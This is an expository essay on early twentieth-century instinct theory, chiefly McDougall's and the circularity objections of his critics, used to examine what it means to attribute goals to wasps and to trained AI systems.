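# Goals, Desires and Dispositions to Act: Instinct Theory and the Attribution of Goals to AI Systems

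## The question and the terms it turns on

People often explain behaviour by its goals. The dog is scratching at the door to get out; the chess program gave up a rook to force mate. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what must be true of the dog or the program for such an explanation to be correct. Some hold that a creature has a goal if its make-up leads it to act in ways that would bring about a certain result. Others think it must also represent the result internally, or feel drawn to it. Psychologists were already arguing about this in the early twentieth century, in their debates over instinct. Engineers who train AI systems now face a version of the same argument, because they want to know what goals their systems have and there is no written statement of those goals to consult.

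The British psychologist William McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), described a mason-wasp that lays its eggs in a mud nest, fills the remaining space with caterpillars and seals the nest. The wasp first stings the caterpillars, paralysing but not killing them, so that the grubs have fresh food. The mother will never see the grubs, and McDougall thought she could have "no knowledge or idea" of what they need.

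Anyone watching a wasp feed her young would say that she is providing for them. She is, in the sense that the young get fed, but rain provides for crops in the same sense. What else must be true inside the wasp for the description to apply literally?

A naturalist once waited until another mud-nesting wasp, one that hunts spiders, had laid an egg on her first spider and left to catch a second. The naturalist then removed the egg and the spider with tweezers, and kept removing each new spider she brought. Over two days the wasp delivered about twenty spiders to a cell that was empty every time she returned, and then she carefully closed it with nothing inside. Whatever drove her did not depend on there being an egg to feed.

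Other wasps do better, including the heath sand-wasp, which Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) studied in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*. Females return to a burrow after two or three days, open it, and only then start bringing more caterpillars. When the researchers left paralysed caterpillars at the entrance, 22 of 25 females refused them just before inspecting the burrow, but 21 of 25 accepted them just after, often less than a minute later. Oi and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on what the female finds in the burrow. That may well be right, but their figures also allow a simpler explanation. Females that were just starting to dig a burrow all refused caterpillars too, and 30 of 33 accepted one after they finished digging, when there was no larva to inspect. Perhaps a female follows a routine in which taking a caterpillar comes after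 opening the burrow. Earlier fieldwork that they cite is harder to explain this way, because it found that females abandon nests that contain parasites and delay bringing more caterpillars if the egg has not hatched. Even so, a wasp could respond to the state of her larva without having any mental picture of a well-fed one.

### Three questions that run together

Part of the trouble is that "is she really providing for her young?" mixes up separate questions.

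One question, which concerns only behaviour, is what counts as goal-directed. A workable definition is behaviour that tends towards one result and adjusts when the usual way to that result is blocked. McDougall looked instead for persistence. In his account, an obstacle intensifies the striving, and the creature gives up only when it reaches the goal, when some stronger tendency takes over, or when it is exhausted. The spider-hunting wasp shows that a creature can persist without adjusting, since she made twenty trips and adjusted nothing.

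Another question is what inner organisation goal-directed behaviour requires. In a 1943 paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues argued that purpose, in animals and machines alike, is no more than control by negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its present state and some end state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) traces a line of biological thinking to that paper. On this account, a thermostat that keeps a room at twenty degrees with a strip of metal and a switch has a purpose. Planning next summer's holiday seems to require more than a thermostat has, but it is not obvious how much more, or of what kind.

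Finally, McDougall thought that instinctive striving always involves feeling but does not require foresight. In animals the feeling is usually blind, "a mere impulse, or craving, or uneasy sense of want", and he kept the word "desire" for an impulse that has become conscious of its end. He allowed that a dog that has followed many trails to a kill probably has some anticipation of what is coming, but he considered its hunting no less instinctive for that.

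Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A guided missile corrects its course but presumably feels nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that could feel pleasure and displeasure but had no capacity to act, and he thought they would still want things.

### Dispositions, representations, desires and goals

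A *disposition* is a standing property that shows itself only in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) gives two apparent counterexamples to the simple definition that something is fragile if, and only if, it would break if struck. A carefully packed glass would not break if struck, though it seems as fragile as ever. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart on hearing the sound. (Some philosophers defend the definition by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*, which is a different disposition.) Both problems also arise with animals and people. A hungry mouse that stays in its hole because there is a cat outside is like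 the packed glass, since it does not act on its disposition to look for food. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is like the dish, since the act does not show a generous disposition. Behaviour in one situation is therefore weak evidence about dispositions, which causes most of the difficulty in inferring goals from behaviour.

An *occurrent* state is one that is going on now, such as a craving for tea. A *standing* desire can persist without producing any thoughts, feelings or actions. For example, a person may want new skates for two or three months, and for most of that time the desire has no such effects. An occurrent desire need not determine what someone does. Someone who gets up and makes breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to be in bed but does not act on it.

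An *internal representation* is a state inside a system that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and is used by the system in acting. A scrub jay's memory of where it buried its food qualifies, because the memory can send the bird to the wrong place. Tree rings do not qualify. They track a tree's age, and can be wrong about it when a run of severe droughts leaves too few of them, but as Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation*, nothing in the tree uses the rings; only an onlooker does. Most of the representations that cognitive scientists discuss serve to inform, but Martínez also describes an imperative kind, which serves to get the system to make its content true. A represented goal would be a representation of this kind.

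Successful action does not always require a representation of the result. A fielder might catch a ball by working out where it will land and going there. Or she might run so that the ball appears to move at constant velocity, which takes her to the right place without any internal representation of that place. The two methods could look the same to a spectator.

*Desire* is the state of wanting something. The definition goes no further because people dispute what that state consists in. Someone who desires tea usually tends to make some, feels an urge if she can't, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. A tendency to act does not seem to be enough by itself, since a woman can tend to stutter without wanting to. The philosopher Dennis Stampe gives the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves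 then make her serve that way. She is disposed to double fault, and her belief helps to bring it about, but she wants to avoid it.

A *goal* is a result that behaviour tends towards and adjusts to reach. Catching the 8.15 train is a commuter's goal if she takes another street when her usual one is closed. Her walk to the station wears down her heels just as reliably, but that is not her goal, because she would not adjust her walk to wear them down if the pavement were soft.

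Goals are also easy to confuse with *functions*. On accounts based on natural selection, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept the ancestors of present animals alive. Similarly, stocking the nest has the function of feeding the grubs, because wasps that stocked their nests left more descendants. Since this function depends on the history of wasps, it applies even to the spider-hunter sealing her empty cell, and it doesn't settle what her goal is or whether she has one.

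McDougall gives an example in which function and goal conflict. A terrier yaps excitedly when it sees a rabbit. Its wild ancestors hunted in packs, and the bark brought the others to help. The terrier hunts alone, so the yapping can only help the rabbit get away. If function depends on history, the bark still has the function of calling the pack, even though it now works against the dog's goal.

### Four accounts of having a goal

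The simplest account is dispositional, on which having a goal is just being disposed to act, across possible situations, in ways that would bring it about (Robert Stalnaker's version adds "if one's beliefs were true"). McDougall also began from dispositions, but he thought an instinct disposes its owner to notice and feel as well as to act, and that striving involves feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a related modern view wide dispositionalism. It counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief or a desire.

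Representationalists require an internal state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. Psychologists look for signs of such a state by, for instance, making a food unappealing to a rat and checking whether the rat still presses the lever that used to deliver it. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a goal, whatever its internal structure, if treating it as having one is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour.

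None of these views is generally accepted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that the purely dispositional view is so popular that even an opponent, Timothy Schroeder, calls it the standard theory of desire. They also quote Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists about belief. If both reports are accurate, a fair number of philosophers may hold one sort of view about desire and another about belief, which is a little awkward because desires and beliefs are supposed to combine to produce action.

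The spider-hunting wasp illustrates how the accounts differ. On the purely dispositional account, she does not have the goal of feeding her young, because when the egg is gone she does nothing that would get any young fed. At most she has the goal of making many deliveries and then closing the cell. An interpretationist would probably agree, because "she wants to feed her young" predicts that she will lay another egg or give up, and she did neither. McDougall could accept all this and still maintain that she felt an urge on every trip, since the experiment doesn't test that claim. For a representationalist, the sealed cell is only weak evidence that nothing in her represented a fed grub, since a creature might have such a representation and fail to check it against what is in front of her.

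### Trained systems

With AI systems the puzzle takes a slightly different form, and following it requires some idea of how engineers make them. Most current systems are neural networks. A *neural network* is a very large piece of arithmetic that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

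where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are the unit's *weights*, b is a constant and f is some simple function, for example one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a, is the unit's *activation*, and it becomes one of the inputs to the next layer. Once training is over, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations are new each time. So the weights are a bit like whatever in the glass makes it fragile, and the activations are a bit like an occurrent state. The comparison does not show that either of them contains a goal.

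If the network's outputs select actions, then the rule by which it turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is its *policy*. A common way to produce a good policy is to train by reward. Engineers let the network act and score what happens with a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or step a number: 1 for winning a game, say, and 0 for losing. A training program then adjusts the weights so that the actions that led to high scores become more probable. In the simplest method it changes each weight w in proportion to

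R × ∂ log π(action | observation) / ∂w

where R is the reward and π(action | observation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The second factor measures how a small change in that weight would alter the action's (log) probability, so a large reward pushes the weights further towards repeating the action. After a great many rounds the network usually scores well.

The reward function is part of the training program, and the network need never receive R as an input. If an engineer deleted the reward function after training, the network would behave exactly as before. Reward selected the policy roughly as survival selected the wasp's stocking of her nest, so the distinction between goal and function applies here too. We can know that a network was trained to win games without knowing whether it pursues winning.

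A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In the initial training, developers adjust the network's weights to raise the probability of the words that actually come next in a very large body of text. They then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, often with rewards that depend on people's judgements or on whether an answer is verified as correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

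In some older kinds of software, you can read the goal directly. A route planner has a field for the destination, and a traditional chess program has a scoring formula that a programmer wrote. For a trained network, engineers design the layers, choose the data and the reward function, and write the training program, but they do not write the weights. A large language model has billions of weights, which are unlabeled and which nobody would know how to set by hand.

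Anyone can type a goal into a language model's instructions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town whose inhabitants each run on a language model, and where one inhabitant's written backstory included planning a Valentine's Day party. That inhabitant invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. But the sentence about the party had that effect only because the model's weights made it act on sentences of that sort. Nobody wrote those weights, and nobody can simply read off them what else the model is disposed to bring about, so researchers have to infer it, either from what the system does across many situations or from its weights and activations.

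## What McDougall meant by an instinct

In 1908, psychologists who wrote about instinct could only infer the goals of an animal such as a wasp from its behaviour. They had to decide how much to infer, and McDougall thought most of them inferred too little.

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), had defined instinct as "compound reflex action". In the simplest reflex, one sensory impression produces one muscle contraction. In a more developed reflex, one impression produces a group of movements, as when a decapitated frog leaps because something irritates its foot. In an instinct, a combination of impressions produces a combination of movements. Spencer's example is a fly-catcher that, immediately after hatching, pecked at an insect and caught it. The bird has to combine signals from the retina and from the muscles that focus and turn its eyes,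 and only the right combination sets off the right movement of head and beak. Spencer called this "purely automatic". He thought that consciousness might begin to appear as the coordination became more complex, but he wanted to study the complexity itself.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James began with what he called the usual definition of instinct, which is acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. He agreed with Spencer that instinctive actions are a kind of reflex. He argued that a cat chases mice and avoids dogs without any notion of life, death or self-preservation. He described its nervous system as largely a bundle of ready-made reactions that are "as fatal as sneezing", meaning as inevitable.

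James nevertheless thought that these reactions feel like something. To a broody hen, a nestful of eggs is a "never-to-be-too-much-sat-upon object", and she needs no more reason to sit on it than we need to eat what tastes good. He also allowed that instincts stop being blind in any animal with a memory. A hen that has already hatched a brood presumably expects chicks the next time. So his definition fits only the first time an animal acts on an instinct, and creatures such as insects that never see their eggs hatch.

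McDougall rejected Spencer's definition outright. He agreed with James that people have a great many instincts, but he did not think blindness belonged in the definition of instinct, and he denied that an instinctive action is merely a reflex.

### The 1908 definition

McDougall defined an instinct as an "inherited or innate psycho-physical disposition". It leads its owner to perceive and attend to objects of a certain class, to feel a particular kind of emotional excitement on perceiving one, and to act towards it in a particular way, or at least to feel an impulse to do so.

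McDougall called instincts "innate" to exclude skills that practice has made automatic, which the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt also called instincts. An instinct can be innate without being present at birth, and McDougall thought that most human instincts ripen at various times between infancy and puberty. An innate instinct can also change with experience. A bird that gets better at building nests over the years is still nesting by instinct.

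"Psycho-physical" means that an instinct has a mental side as well as a bodily one, which is an inherited arrangement of nerves. McDougall believed that nobody could fully describe the resulting behaviour "in purely mechanical terms". An instinct is a *disposition* because it exists even when it is inactive. The right object usually sets it off, but some instincts also require a temporary bodily state, such as hunger, that keeps them excitable.

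The clause about attention covers cases like the terrier that becomes "blind and deaf" to everything except a rabbit's trail. One impression dominates all the others reaching the dog, so McDougall inferred that its nervous system was specially fitted to receive it. McDougall (1912) developed the point in *Psychology* using solitary wasps. One species hunts only caterpillars, another only grasshoppers and another only spiders, though their grubs could probably live on almost any of these. A wasp may spend hours looking for her species' prey among other creatures that would apparently do just as well. She has never watched another wasp hunt, so she must inherit the ability to recognise her prey. McDougall called this ability a *cognitive* disposition.

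The way she handles the prey is inherited too. Wasps of one species walk backwards when they drag it home. This gives them more power with a heavy load, but they also do it when the load is so light that they could run forwards. McDougall attributed such behaviour to a *conative* disposition, a disposition to strive in a certain way. In his 1912 account, an instinct is a cognitive disposition with an inborn link to a conative one.

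The last clause of the 1908 definition, about feeling an impulse, allows an instinct to be at work without visible behaviour. A man who keeps his hands in his pockets while someone insults him may still feel a strong impulse to hit back. This seems sensible, and it handles cases like the hungry mouse that stays in its hole because of the cat. It also means that we can never conclude an instinct is absent just because we don't see the behaviour.

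### Three parts, one of them fixed

McDougall thought every instinct has a receiving part, a central part and a motor part, and that nervous excitement passes through them in that order. The receiving part is a group of nerve cells that takes in signals from the sense organs, and its activity corresponds to knowing the object. The central part, which he suspected lay in the basal ganglia deep in the brain, sends impulses to the heart, lungs, blood vessels and glands, and its activity corresponds to emotion. The motor part sends impulses to the muscles that move the body, and its activity corresponds to the felt impulse to act.

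McDougall argued that experience can change the receiving part and the motor part independently, but that the central part stays the same throughout life. For example, an adult may become angry at things an infant would not notice. He may have learned to box, to reach for a sword instead of raising his fist, or to do nothing, but his heart still pounds and his face still flushes.

If an instinct's triggers and movements can both change, something else has to make it the same instinct before and after the change. McDougall therefore relied on emotions to tell one instinct from another. He complained that earlier writers had treated animals' instinctive actions and human emotions as unrelated topics.

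In a chapter he added to a later edition of the book, which also lists seven outward marks of purposive behaviour, McDougall put more weight on the goal. A courting pigeon struts, bows, coos, chases and pecks. These movements are united by the result they tend to bring about, and no single one defines what the pigeon is doing. McDougall now had two ways of identifying an instinct, by its emotion and by its goal. He evidently expected them to agree, but they might not always. A cat might feel one sort of excitement when stalking a mouse and quite another when begging at the table, though both behaviours get it fed.

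### The birds that learned to fear men

Experience can make the receiving part more selective, as when wild animals that live beside a railway learn to ignore the trains. It can also make an instinct respond to something new. McDougall's example was the birds of an uninhabited island, which show no fear when men first arrive. Once the men begin shooting, the birds soon start to fly away whenever a man approaches. Loud noises could frighten them from the start, but now the sight of a man frightens them too.

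McDougall rejected the explanation that the birds saw one of their number fall crying to the ground when a man came near, inferred that he had wounded it, and concluded that he might hurt them too. He considered this anthropomorphic and added that it would be a mistake even about "a community of philosophers and logicians", presumably because one can conclude that something is dangerous without being afraid of it.

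Another possibility is that the sight of a man brings back the idea of the gunshot, and that the idea then arouses fear by the same route as a real bang:

sight of man → idea of gunshot → fear → flight

Many psychologists accepted an explanation of this sort, and McDougall considered it much closer to the truth. But it requires the birds to have an idea of a gunshot when no gun is firing, and he believed that only human beings and the higher animals can think of absent things in that way. He therefore preferred a simpler explanation, on which the sight of a man has accompanied the birds' fear so often that it now arouses fear directly:

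sight of man → fear → flight

The fear instinct has acquired a new "afferent inlet", McDougall's term for a way in from the senses. The man can now cause fear directly, without first having to call up an idea of the gun.

He gave two reasons for thinking so. First, in many animals, certain sights, smells and sounds can all arouse fear before the animal has had any experience of them. If an instinct can have several inlets from birth, experience could plausibly add another. The second reason, which he considered the best evidence, came from introspection. A person who has injured us may later make us afraid or angry without our thinking of the injury, and sometimes we cannot remember it even when we try.

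Most people will recognise the experience, but it proves less than McDougall wanted. It shows that people can be afraid without consciously remembering why, though a stored memory of the injury might still be causing the fear unnoticed. The birds' behaviour fits the remembered gunshot and the direct link equally well, since in either case they see a man and fly away.

The two explanations make different predictions if the birds later stop fearing gunshots. Suppose the men leave, a machine on the island keeps making harmless bangs until the birds ignore them, and then a man comes back. He should frighten the birds less than before if the sight of him works by reviving the idea of a bang, but just as much if it arouses fear directly. McDougall did not describe such a test. He relied on his general view about which animals can have ideas, and that view looks doubtful for at least some birds,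 since scrub jays remember where they have buried their food.

Even McDougall's preferred explanation requires some representation, because the birds still have to recognise a man. He held that an instinct begins with a perception that has "significance or meaning for the animal". In the 1912 book he also described the human mind as containing a disposition for every kind of object it can think of, so that the known world is "represented in detail" there. He therefore accepted that an instinct can include representations of *objects*, but on his account the birds don't need an idea of anything absent, such as the gunshot that first frightened them or the safe place they are flying to.

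### Activity and disposition

By the 1920s many American psychologists wanted to drop instincts altogether. The philosopher John Dewey argued that habit was the key to social psychology and that there were no separate instincts. The psychologist Knight Dunlap proposed replacing instincts with desires. McDougall replied in *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts* (1924) that both confused an activity with the disposition to engage in it.

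McDougall would say that we inherit a disposition to become angry rather than anger itself. A fit of rage is an occurrent state, but the disposition persists when we are calm.

He argued for the distinction using the desire to conform, which was on Dunlap's own list of desires. Somebody who feels this desire on Monday and again on Thursday has had two desires of the same kind, because the first ended on Monday. McDougall thought we may assume that both arise from one enduring feature of the person's constitution, and he provisionally accepted Dunlap's suggestion that this feature might lie in the chemistry of some internal organ.

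This seems right. If nothing in the person lasted from Monday to Thursday, the return of the same sort of desire would be a coincidence. But it doesn't follow that each kind of desire comes from a single lasting feature. Our conformist might have been afraid of ridicule on Monday and too tired to argue on Thursday.

Dunlap had taken the unchanging centre of an instinct to be the emotion itself. McDougall replied that it was "a fact of mental structure", which we can define only through its expressions. These include conscious experiences, such as anger or fearful aversion, and bodily changes and movements that tend to satisfy the impulse. He said that a psychologist who lists these mental dispositions is doing the same sort of work as an anatomist who lists the muscles. The comparison is generous, because an anatomist can examine a muscle directly, whereas McDougall could only infer a disposition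 from its expressions.

In the reply, McDougall also changed his theory slightly. In 1908 he had assigned the felt impulse to the motor part, which experience can alter, but had also said that the impulse keeps its quality however much the movements change. In 1924 he described the centre as "affective-conative", so that it accounted for the impulse as well as the emotion. This removes the tension, though he offered no new evidence about the nerves for the change.

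Jusmani's *Mcdougall’s hormic theory and its influence on subsequent psychological thought* (1969) describes McDougall's whole approach as "dispositional". McDougall eventually replaced the word "instinct" with "propensity". A reviewer in The Spectator (1932) thought this a considerable improvement because "propensity" does not suggest a separate faculty of the mind.

### Impulse, desire and foresight

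In McDougall's account, an instinct is a disposition, and a desire is one of the things it can produce. A terrier asleep by the fire has its hunting instinct but no desire to catch anything. When it picks up a rabbit's scent, the instinct becomes active and the dog feels an impulse. If the dog also anticipates the kill, the impulse becomes a desire.

McDougall's 1912 book gives the example of a man who takes a job abroad and saves money to go home, constantly picturing the place and what he will enjoy there. This man has a desire in the full sense. A "dull-minded peasant" in the same position might be just as homesick without being able to picture his return or explain what is wrong with him. McDougall thought we can understand this second man because we have all felt a vague unrest that only one thing would relieve. In much the same way, we can understand a dog that refuses food when shut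 up far from home.

McDougall thinks that exercising an instinct always involves a felt impulse, so he does not hold the purely dispositional view. A clockwork terrier that behaved exactly like a real one would not have a hunting instinct in his sense.

In 1908 McDougall thought an animal could act on instinct without representing its goal. He wrote that the lower animals and very young children no doubt often act on instinct with no awareness of the end, while an experienced dog probably has some. In 1912 he thought that a nesting bird foresees "no more than the immediate effect" of each step. But in the later chapter he claimed that even the more primitive forms of striving involve "some conscious reference to some goal". Jusmani reports the same idea, that a cat trying to get at food anticipates it, however vaguely.

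This is a real shift towards the representational view, since a vague reference to a goal is still a reference to it. McDougall's argument for it is weak, however. He observed that our own strivings range continuously from carefully planned action to cases where we know only that we want something, and he concluded that we may call the whole series "purposive". Perhaps we may, but a feature present at one end of a continuous series can be absent at the other, so the wasp could be at the far end and refer to nothing.

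### What he observed and what he assumed

McDougall admitted that nobody can directly observe the mental side of an instinct. An onlooker can see that an animal responds to one thing among many, bristles or crouches, and persists when something gets in its way. From this he inferred that the animal perceives something meaningful, feels an emotion, and has an impulse or craving. He added that it finds obstruction painful, progress pleasant and success satisfying. He based much of this on analogy with our own experience.

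We can hardly avoid analogies of this kind because, as McDougall pointed out in 1912, each of us knows only his own consciousness directly and has to infer other people's from their behaviour. He conceded that the difficulty is "still more formidable" with animals.

The analogy is fairly convincing for a dog, whose body resembles ours and whose signs of fear or anger are easy to recognise, but much less so for a wasp. McDougall claimed to recognise the symptoms of particular emotions in the "animals most nearly allied to ourselves", yet he concluded that every kind of instinctive behaviour involves emotion, "however faint". With insects he had to rely mainly on persistence, which is poor evidence of feeling because a thermostat also persists in heating a room while a window is open.

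But some well-adjusted human behaviour also has no feeling attached. Spencer observed that when we reach for an object, we are conscious of wanting it but "wholly unconscious" of the muscular adjustments that get the hand there. Introspection cannot tell us whether a wasp stinging a caterpillar in just the right place is like our wanting the object or like our fingers closing on it, because we find both in ourselves.

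James also interpreted animals by analogy with human beings. He imagined the "voluptuous thrill" of a fly that finds the one piece of carrion on which it can lay its eggs, but he still regarded the egg-laying as a reflex. So even if the analogy establishes that animals have feelings, McDougall needs a further argument to show that their instincts are not mechanical.

Much of his account still holds without the analogy. The wasp still has an inborn disposition to single out caterpillars and treat them in a certain way, and we can learn this by watching wasps. This version would be much closer to the purely dispositional view. McDougall would have rejected it, since he called any definition that left out the mental side "worse than useless because misleading". He thought nobody could understand human conduct without the mental side, which may well be true, but that is not much of a reason to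 include it in the definition of a wasp's instinct.

### Where habits get their force

McDougall attributed instincts to humans as well as animals. In 1908 he wrote that instincts are, directly or indirectly, "the prime movers of all human activity". Without them, he said, a person would lie motionless, like clockwork without its mainspring. In his view, instincts set the ends and the intellect only finds means to them. Pleasure and pain guide the choice of means by prolonging an activity or cutting it short, but they do not set ends either.

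McDougall made a partial exception for habits. He allowed that a habit becomes a source of motive power through repetition, but maintained that people form habits only in the service of their instincts. By 1924 he had withdrawn this concession for habits of movement. Dewey held that every habit has an urgency of its own, but McDougall argued that habits of movement are "mere inert machinery" and do nothing until an instinct supplies an impulse.

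The 1924 claim does not follow from the claim about origins, because a habit might begin in the service of an instinct and later run without it. Suppose a woman sets out for the shops on a Saturday and absent-mindedly drives to her office instead. McDougall could say that some instinctive impulse got her into the car and the habit only steered. Even if that is right, the habit determined where she ended up, and she did not want to go there that day.

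## Whether a disposition explains the behaviour it is inferred from

McDougall inferred instincts from behaviour and then used them to explain behaviour. For example, he would infer a parental instinct from a hen sitting on her eggs, then cite that instinct to explain why she sits on them. Around 1920 several critics concluded that this kind of answer explains nothing.

The standard illustration is a joke from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Doctors examining a candidate for their profession ask him why opium makes people sleep. They applaud when he replies, in comic Latin, that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleep.

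In *Nature as Nurture* (1972), the American psychologist Richard Herrnstein describes two critics who complained that an instinct does not explain the behaviour it is inferred from. G. C. Field argued that an instinct of gregariousness does not explain why cattle herd together, just as a faculty for mathematics does not explain why someone can solve an equation. Ayres made the complaint as a joke, suggesting that his opponents had an instinct for believing in instincts.

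The charge of circularity can be set out in premises:

1. The only evidence that an animal has a certain instinct is the behaviour that the instinct supposedly causes.
2. If that is the only evidence, then to say that the animal has the instinct is just to say that it behaves in that way.
3. Nobody can explain why an animal behaves in some way by repeating that it does.

Conclusion: the instinct does not explain the behaviour.

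Premise 2 is false as a general rule. A householder who finds a muddy footprint under a broken window may have no other evidence of a burglar, but "a burglar came in" means much more than "there is a footprint here". It also implies that something may be missing and that somebody owns a muddy shoe of that size. So the critics have to show that "she has a parental instinct" implies nothing beyond the behaviour it is inferred from.

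McDougall accepted that naming an instinct must add to what we can see in the action, and he thought it often does. Kantor quotes his example in *The Problem of Instincts and Its Relation to Social Psychology* (1923). McDougall handles a young white rat and puts it back in its cage, where the mother hops about in agitation, seizes it in her mouth and drags it to the back. An onlooker who knows that hungry rats sometimes eat their young expects her to eat it, but McDougall tells him not to worry, because she is acting from the maternal instinct. If she then ate it, McDougall would have been wrong, and the same dragging would have come from the food-seeking instinct.

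Kantor objected that if the prediction fails, McDougall only has to apply a different name. This seems wrong about the rat, because if she had eaten, that would have refuted what McDougall said about this mother on this occasion. But the objection seems right about the general theory. Nothing she did could have refuted the claim that *some* instinct was at work, as long as McDougall could choose the instinct afterwards.

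### Sorting acts by their results

In *Are There Any Instincts?* (1919), Dunlap objected to grouping acts into instincts by their results in the outside world. By that method, the "instinct of flight" covers whatever gets an animal away from a dangerous place, and the "parental instinct" covers whatever results in the care of the child. He accepted the word "instinct" for the connected movements of a baby's face, throat and gut when it sucks, which it does without having learned how.

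Dunlap compared sorting acts into instincts to filing. We can use two headings or a thousand, depending on what we want the files for. There is an "amatory instinct" as well as a "reproductive" one only if it is useful to separate copulation from conception and birth. Sorting acts this way doesn't explain them, just as filing letters by client or by date doesn't explain why anyone wrote them.

The trouble starts when a psychologist forgets that he chose the headings under which he classifies behaviour. Dunlap complained of a writer who posited a pugnacious instinct and then inferred from it that there would always be wars. He also pointed out that the same act belongs under several headings. In his example, a primitive man makes many of the same movements when he chases a deer for food as when he chases a woman. Dunlap thought that every activity an animal is capable of contributes to reproduction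 at some time, which is how Freud's followers concluded that there is only one instinct.

He therefore expected as many social psychologies as there were lists of instincts. He compared them to Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry, each of which follows from its own postulates.

There were many lists of instincts. The sociologist Luther Lee Bernard, in *Instinct* (1924), collected examples from psychologists, novelists and newspapers. One psychoanalyst reduced everything to hunger and love. McDougall was sure of seven instincts and less sure of several more. Max Meyer listed eight, including sleeping and moving in a straight line when short of food, and Edward Thorndike listed scores.

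Bernard sorted uses of the word "instinct" into four kinds. Some writers used it with hardly any meaning, as in "instinct with perfume". Others applied it to anything automatic, including habits, and others to loosely described tendencies that they took to be inherited. Bernard accepted only the fourth use, which refers to definite inherited acts. One of his examples is a New York schoolteacher, accused of disloyalty in 1917, who did not consider it his duty to develop "instinctive respect" for the President in his students. Respect that a teacher has to develop is not inherited, so it is not an instinct in the sense Bernard accepted.

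Bernard wanted to count instincts by their nerves and muscles. Clasping with the fingers and clasping with the toes use different nerves, so he counted at least two clasping instincts where William James counted one. Bernard thought an instinct's goal was "not a part of the instinctive mechanism" but something an onlooker reads into the behaviour. He doubted, for example, that hunting has a single purpose, since there might be as many purposes as kinds of hunter and prey.

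Dewey's objection in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) was different. He agreed that people are born with impulses, but denied that these come in separate kinds that a psychologist could list. Fear of the dentist, for example, is not much like fear of ghosts, though we call both "fear". Society also shapes what an impulse becomes, so fear may turn into cowardice, caution or respect for superiors. Dewey concluded that psychologists should study the social situations that encourage or discourage our impulses.

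McDougall replied that we can hardly find out how a situation encourages a tendency unless we have some idea what the tendency is. He did not think it mattered that people classify things for a purpose, because understanding human nature is a good one. If the existing lists disagreed, he said, someone as able as Dewey should help improve them. These are fair points, but his comparison with the anatomist's list of muscles does not help him, because it assumes that impulses have boundaries as muscles do, which Dewey denied.

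McDougall conceded Dunlap's point about overlapping movements. A pair of pigeons uses practically every movement it can make in the course of courting, building a nest, sitting on the eggs and feeding the young. In the early 1920s he therefore gave up the idea that an instinct includes a fixed set of movements, and held instead that several instincts can produce the same ones. This accounts for the overlap but makes the circularity worse. If any instinct can produce almost any movement, we need something other than the movements to tell which instinct is producing them.

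He also argued that teachers, doctors and social workers kept finding the theory useful, and that practical use is the final test of a psychological theory. This doesn't help against Dunlap, who never denied that the groupings were useful, because a way of grouping behaviour can be useful without explaining it.

### Unobservable causes

McDougall had answered that the desires Dunlap wanted to replace instincts with were instincts under another name. In *Instinct and Desire* (1925), Dunlap tried to explain the difference. He used "desire" to mean something on the same level as a sensation. We can observe a desire in this sense by introspection, as we can a stomach-ache. Physically, it is a condition of some tissue outside the nervous system that stimulates our internal sense organs.

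He said that an instinct is neither behaviour nor consciousness, but apparently determines both. He did not know what McDougall could mean by a "mental structure" other than the pattern of conscious processes that actually occur. He therefore classed instincts with the "faculties of the mind", such as the will, which earlier psychologists had used to explain whatever the mind did. He thought that explaining an act by a faculty was as easy as explaining a plague by the anger of the sun-god.

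Dunlap did not address McDougall's best argument, that a recurring desire must have some lasting source. He could have said the source is a gland, but a gland that regularly produces a certain desire has a disposition to produce it. He would then have been disagreeing with McDougall about where the disposition is, not whether it exists.

It is also not much of an objection that nobody can observe an instinct. Dunlap remarked that McDougall's instincts seemed to be something like potential energy, and he did not mean it as a compliment. Yet physicists get on very well with potential energy. For a rock of mass *m* on a ledge at height *h*, they calculate

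E = mgh

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the rock weighs ten kilograms and the ledge is five metres up, E is about 490 joules. From this they can predict, ignoring air resistance, that the rock will hit the ground at √(2gh), or roughly ten metres per second. Nobody has to push it off first to find out. McDougall had nothing like this for the hen. The only way to measure the strength of her parental instinct was to see how she behaved with her eggs.

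### Kuo's kittens

Dunlap and Bernard both accepted that people and animals inherit some reactions, but the Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo, at his most radical, did not. He published *Giving Up Instincts in Psychology* as a third-year student in California and wanted "to rescue psychology from armchair speculation", according to *Zing-Yang Kuo and behavior epigenesis based on animal experiments* (Qian, Chen and Guo, 2018). Herrnstein reports that Kuo denied even a sexual instinct, because passenger pigeons raised among ring-doves later tried to mate with ring-doves.

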